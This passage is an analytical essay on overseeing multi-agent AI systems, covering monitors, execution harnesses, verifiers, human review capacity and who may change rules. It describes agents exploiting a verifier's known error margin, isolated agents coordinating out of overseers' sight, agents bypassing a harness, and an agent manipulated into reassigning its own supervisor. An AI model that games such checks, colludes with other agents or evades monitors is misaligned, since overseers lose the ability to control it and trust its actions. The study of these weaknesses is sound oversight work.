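Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing agents are reluctant to punish their own members. In 30 voted constitutions, they found no rule that directed agents to spend resources to punish one another, but 29 contained some other penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. The highest-scoring voted constitution for public goods included a statement that the system would deduct missing contributions automatically.

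No part of the simulation carried out these penalties. The agents had written rules for a governor that did not exist, so it seems more likely that they expected someone else to enforce the rules than that they objected to punishment. Adding a program that applied the penalties they voted for would test this explanation and also show whether agents can write good rules for an external governor.

The evolved constitutions had no outside enforcer either. Both kinds of rule were text in the agents' prompts, and the agents decided whether to follow them. The experiment therefore compares ways of writing rules and provides little evidence on whether a group needs an outside enforcer.

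Even as a test of who should write the rules, the comparison favours the external search. The search could try out many constitutions in complete games, and its instructions included the formula for the stability score. The voting agents did not see the formula, had no debate before they voted and played their first ten turns without any rules. Niranjani and colleagues also chose the evolved constitution that scored best on the same ten random seeds they used for the main comparison, which may have inflated its score somewhat. A fairer test would give the voting agents the formula and as many practice games as the search had, then compare both sets of rules on new seeds. It would also use several language models, since others might vote differently or follow written rules less literally.

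Niranjani and colleagues propose a hybrid in which agents start with an evolved constitution and amend it as conditions change. At a multiplier of 0.75, the agents would have to notice that contributions had become wasteful and repeal the rule that required them. The voting groups knew the multiplier and still contributed about a third of their tokens, so the hybrid's agents probably would not do this without help.

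## When does a governor fail, and who oversees it?

The evolved constitution for the public goods game kept agents contributing after contributions had become wasteful, because nothing checked the rule against its results. An external governor can keep enforcing an outdated rule in the same way. Even with a good rule, it can fail if its monitor misses violations or if more cases arrive than anyone can review.

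### What the monitor cannot observe

Much of the theory of rules for software agents assumed that a monitor observes everything the agents do. In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout dropped that assumption and analysed different types of monitor.

A governor cannot enforce a distinction that its monitor cannot observe. Suppose the laboratory gives A, B and C daily shares of 40, 30 and 30 processor-hours, but its meter shows only the total. If the meter reads 110, somebody has used too much, but the governor cannot tell who. If it reads 100, all three may have obeyed, or A may have taken 50 hours while B used only 20. In that second case the governor has no chance of catching A, so no fine would deter it.

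The laboratory could buy a meter for each agent, or it could replace the three shares with a rule that its meter can check, such as a limit on the total. The governor could enforce that rule perfectly, but B would lose its protection against A.

In a group, the monitor also has to cover what the agents tell one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had coordinated with one another in an incident that July.

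### When the model no longer matches the system

The execution harness that Gu and Zhu designed for a software-release agent relies on a model of the system. They prove that a supervisor that is safe in the model also keeps the real system safe if four assumptions hold. They also show that all four are necessary, using cases in which breaking just one leads to an unsafe state.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
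|---|---|
| The model starts in the system's real state | The model starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Each real step matches the step the harness records | The harness mistakes a command to delete the live database for one to delete a test copy |
| Every state that the model permits is really safe | The designer forgot to forbid states in which a password has leaked |
| Every consequential action and outside event goes through the harness | An agent reaches the deployment service directly, or nobody reports that releases are frozen |

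The designer has to get the first and third right when writing the model. The second depends mainly on the software that translates an agent's request into a step of the model, which Gu and Zhu consider the part most prone to error. An operator can keep agents from bypassing the harness by isolating them and withholding the credentials the tools need.

Outside events are harder to deal with. The harness receives the results of the calls it runs, and it can require people to enter approvals through its own interface, but it can detect an incident only if a person or another system reports it. If a report describes an event that should be impossible in the current state, the harness stops admitting actions and alerts a human, so some modelling errors cause only delays.

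A late report causes no such alarm. If releases were frozen ten minutes ago, the report still fits the model when it arrives, but the agent may have published a patch in the meantime. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness could check the current status with the source of freezes before it admits a release. The release must then take effect before anything else can happen, because otherwise a freeze could begin between the check and the release.

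### When agents satisfy the measure and miss the goal

A governor often measures a proxy that is easier to observe than the goal itself. The Cournot governor, for example, tracked patterns of output, although buyers care about prices. Agents that adapt to a proxy can satisfy it without serving the goal, whether or not they intend to.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop run by Claudius, an agent built on Claude models. Claudius gave too many discounts and free items, so Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage it. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also reduced revenue. Counting only discounts would therefore have overstated the improvement. Anthropic does not suggest that the agents were trying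 to get around a target, and it does not give the value of the refunds and credits, so the net effect is unclear.

A precise physical measure can have the same problem. Ghoroghi imagines an office building where a verifier, a computer model of the building, checks commands before they reach the cooling system. One agent earns more money the more it reduces the building's electricity use. It proposes a plan under which the top floor would reach 27.5 degrees. The verifier adds a one-degree margin of error, which puts the temperature above the 28-degree limit, and rejects the plan. The agent's next plan has a predicted peak of 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 with the margin, and the verifier accepts it.

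The check works here, but the agent has a reason to use almost the whole margin every time. If the margin covers 95 per cent of the model's errors, and errors in both directions are equally likely, a plan that uses all of it will exceed the ceiling about once in 40 events. Breaches become more frequent if the agent learns which plans the model rates too favourably. Ghoroghi applies Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people use it for control, to verifiers whose error bounds the agents know. The verifier in the example recalculates its margin weekly from its past errors, which should help if it does so separately for the kinds of plan the agents tend to choose.

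### A supervisor with the same blind spots

Cash had to approve all of the shop's financial decisions. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. That ratio could be reasonable if most requests were good ones. A stronger sign of trouble is that neither agent saw a problem when an engineer asked the shop for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash even praised the idea. A staff member then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Anthropic observes that Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots, which made sense because both ran on the same model.

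A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share e of its decisions, and its supervisor misses a share m of ordinary mistakes. If a further share s of the agent's mistakes comes from blind spots that both have, the share of decisions with an undetected mistake is

e × [s + (1 − s) × m]

Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10 per cent of its decisions (e) and its supervisor misses 10 per cent of ordinary mistakes (m). If they have no common blind spots, 1 per cent of decisions contain an undetected mistake. Adding a second supervisor of the same kind, which misses ordinary mistakes independently of the first, would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. If half of the agent's mistakes come from blind spots common to all three, the second supervisor would reduce the rate only from 5.5 per cent to about 5 per cent.

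Project Vend cannot show how large s is, because it did not test a manager built on a different model. Such a manager might still share the agents' problems. Anthropic suspects that many of these came from training the agents to be helpful, and other companies train their models to be helpful too. The shop ran on models from 2025. Newer ones may know about the onion law, but a newer pair would probably share other gaps.

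One of Anthropic's most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The check brought in facts from outside the model, whereas Cash mostly added another opinion from the same model.

### More calls than people can review

Human reviewers have different blind spots, but there may not be enough of them. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents that each make 60 tool calls an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review a call. Each hour's 60,000 calls take 500 hours to review, so the firm needs 500 reviewers at work at any time. If an automatic filter sends only 1 per cent of the calls to human reviewers, five reviewers are enough.

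The filter then decides 99 per cent of calls without human help. It has to flag few harmless calls and nearly all the harmful ones, because reviewers cannot stop a call they never receive. The table assumes that 60 of the 60,000 calls are harmful.

| Harmful calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Calls to review per hour | Reviewers needed | Harmful calls missed by the filter per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
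| 90% | 0.9% | 593 | 5 | 6 |
| 99% | 0.9% | 599 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 5% | 3,051 | 26 | 6 |

The first two filters need the same number of reviewers, but the first misses ten times as many harmful calls, so a firm could not tell them apart by its reviewers' workload alone. A filter also has to consider calls in context. If it examined each call separately, it would never flag a request like agent C's at noon in the laboratory.

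Five reviewers would be fully occupied. If an incident doubled the number of flagged calls for an hour, about 600 calls would be waiting at the end, and the reviewers could clear them only if a quiet period followed. Until then, the governor would have to make the agents wait or let calls through without review.

Because monitoring uses resources, Criado's *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* proposes a monitor that selects which of its limited resources to deploy. A firm might review a random sample of the calls the filter has cleared. Checking 1 per cent of them would take about five more reviewers. If the filter missed six harmful calls an hour, the sample would find one about every 17 hours. That offers little direct protection, but it lets the firm estimate how much the filter misses, which it cannot do from the flagged calls.

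### Should governance be built into the agents?

Joshi and Shukla, in *Governance- and Security-by-Design*, draw a much broader conclusion from the limits of human review, claiming that external oversight cannot scale with autonomy. They point out that ten yes-or-no choices already produce 1,024 possible paths, while people's capacity to monitor them grows slowly. Assessments also go out of date as systems change, and interrupting a fast system for review is disruptive. They therefore propose building governance into the system, with specialised agents that observe the working agents' internal states and reasoning. These governance agents can prevent an action, ask for human help or shut the system down.

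Their main evidence comes from three deployments, in medical diagnosis, financial risk assessment and legal document analysis. They report 35 to 45 per cent fewer safety incidents than in systems with traditional external monitoring, and that problems were found 4.7 days earlier on average. They do not say how many incidents there were or how they chose the systems for comparison. The number of incidents matters because chance could easily explain a fall from ten to six, but probably not one from 1,000 to 600.

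Joshi and Shukla also tested code written by GPT-4, a model from 2023. When they told the model to write efficient code, 42.7 per cent of the results had memory-safety faults, which can let an attacker corrupt or read a program's data. With their governance agents, 14.4 per cent did. This is evidence that checking code helps. But they compared their agents only with no governance, so the experiment does not show that built-in checks work better than external ones.

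The argument about scale applies mainly to people who review a system periodically. An external governor can be a program that checks every action as it happens, as Gu and Zhu's harness does. The harness needs only the current state, so it doesn't have to follow 1,024 paths. However, the number of states can become unmanageable in a large group. Built-in governance may need human reviewers too. In the three deployments, an average of 2.4 per cent of decisions required intervention or human review. The firm with 60,000 calls an hour would need 12 reviewers if people handled all of these decisions there.

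Built-in checks are also more likely to share the agents' faults. Governance agents that run on the same model may have the same blind spots, as Cash did, and text that misleads a working agent may also mislead a governance agent that reads it. Joshi and Shukla acknowledge that nobody has studied well enough whether their governance agents can be manipulated, including by the agents they supervise.

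A built-in monitor that can read the agents' reasoning may detect problems that their actions do not reveal. The harness, for example, cannot detect a backdoor in an approved patch. A system could use both, with built-in monitors raising alarms and a separate component deciding what to permit.

### One governor, many governors or two loops

A central governor can check the group's total and apply the same version of the rules to every agent, but its failure affects the whole group. Placing a governor beside each agent, as in law-governed interaction, only partly avoids this weakness, because one bug can disable all the governors at once if they run the same software.

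Local decisions that are each reasonable can also cause harm when combined. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) gives the example of a company's network. One agent mistakes a surge of customers for an attack and holds back their traffic. A second sees traffic fall and switches off servers. The first then releases the traffic, and too few servers are left to handle it. Without something to steady the agents, the system swings back and forth and eventually collapses.

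Goujon, an engineer at IBM, proposes two loops of control. In the first, an agent negotiates with the agents that its action directly affects, and suspends the action if they cannot agree. Agreement does not make an action permissible, since the agents may agree to break a rule or an attacker may control one of them. The second loop therefore requires separate approval:

1. An agent proposes an action.
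2. A decision component compares it with the written policy and records its verdict.
3. If the verdict is favourable, another component issues a permit for that action, which expires after a limited time.
4. A checkpoint in front of the affected resource verifies the permit, logs the action and lets it through.

The first loop scales well because each agent negotiates with only a few others. The second can enforce limits for the whole group, such as a budget, but most actions have to wait for approval. Goujon's target for approval is half a second. If the approving components are unavailable, agents can continue within narrow limits those components approved in advance.

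This division of work prevents an agent from approving its own proposal, but an attacker who controls the decision component can still authorise anything. Even a sound decision component will give the same wrong verdict every time it receives the same false information. Goujon therefore wants the decisive facts to come from components other than the agent under review.

For the swinging network, Goujon proposes that an agent reverse its last decision only if this would bring at least a minimum improvement. That minimum is hard to set, because slow corrections can also cause swings. His book proposes a design but reports no measurements, so it is still unknown whether the two loops would work better than one governor.

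### Who may change the rules?

At Anthropic's shop, the supervised agent, Claudius, briefly had some say over who supervised it. It was holding a vote on the manager's name when an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. After more confusion, Claudius announced that a human colleague had been elected the shop's actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to step in and give the job to Cash. Agents can reasonably comment on their governor, but they should not be able to appoint it or edit its rules.

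In Goujon's design, agents cannot write to the store that holds the policy. One person drafts each change, and two others must sign it if it gives agents more freedom. Either signer can impose a restriction immediately and notify the others afterwards. Nobody may both write and audit the same rules. These safeguards prevent one careless or dishonest person from loosening a rule, but two who conspire could still do it, and the checkpoint could not distinguish their policy from a legitimate one.

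Goujon justifies the fast route for restrictions by arguing that refusing an action creates no new security risk. That is often true, but a refusal can cause other harm, as when a freeze delays an urgent patch. Where stopping is dangerous, an emergency restriction should come with instructions for what the agents may still do.

Ghoroghi instead makes more important rules harder to change. In his office building example, temperatures normally have to stay between 21 and 26 degrees. The tenants' agent can raise the upper limit by one degree for a particular event, as long as the system logs the agent's consent. Changing the absolute ceiling of 28 degrees requires advance notice, the consent of every affected group and human approval. The ceiling protects people who are not part of the negotiation, including those who tolerate heat badly. The strict procedure also makes it harder to correct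 a ceiling that was wrong from the start.

### Logs, appeals and the power to stop

People can oversee a governor only if they can find out what it did. Ghoroghi's verifier keeps an append-only log, so it can add entries but can't change old ones. For the cooling request, the log would contain both plans, the tenants' consent, the model's version and margin of error, the refusal, the final command and the temperatures that followed. Everyone bound by the rules could read it.

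In Goujon's design, the checkpoint logs each action before letting it through, and rejects any action it cannot log. The log still omits actions that bypass the checkpoint, so Goujon proposes comparing it with records that the resources keep separately, such as a database's list of changes. An agent's written account of its reasoning can help explain an honest mistake, but it proves nothing if an attacker controls the agent.

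An agent whose plan the verifier refuses can revise the plan or appeal. The cooling request arrives at 13:20:00 and must be settled within 60 seconds. The verifier refuses the first plan at 13:20:19 and accepts the revised one at 13:20:47. An appeal goes to an independent body, whose members examine the verifier's record of past errors. They are unlikely to decide before the deadline, so an appeal probably cannot get the refused plan approved in time. It can still lead to compensation and to corrections to the verifier.

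An agent can use the verifier's reasons for a refusal to revise its plan or contest the decision. It also learns from them exactly where the limits are, which Gu and Zhu's harness is designed to conceal. Ghoroghi wants the verifier's error bounds to be public as well, though he warns that agents may exploit them. One compromise would be to give human auditors the full record and tell agents only which rule they broke. The agents would then need more attempts to find an acceptable plan and have more difficulty showing that a refusal was wrong.

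When the governor is faulty, people need an independent way to overrule it. Goujon proposes an emergency stop that does not rely on the components that approve actions. After a stop caused by a bad rule, the operator restores the earlier policy as a new version and cancels every permit issued under the faulty policy. Switching back to the old version could reinstate permits that the operator had already revoked.

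The people who hold these powers can make mistakes, and adding another layer of supervisors would not solve the problem, because they could make mistakes too. Ghoroghi compares the verifier to a court, which can be worth having even though it is imperfect. The comparison holds only if the verifier's mistakes can be corrected the way a court's can, through public reasons, a record and a route of appeal to somebody else.
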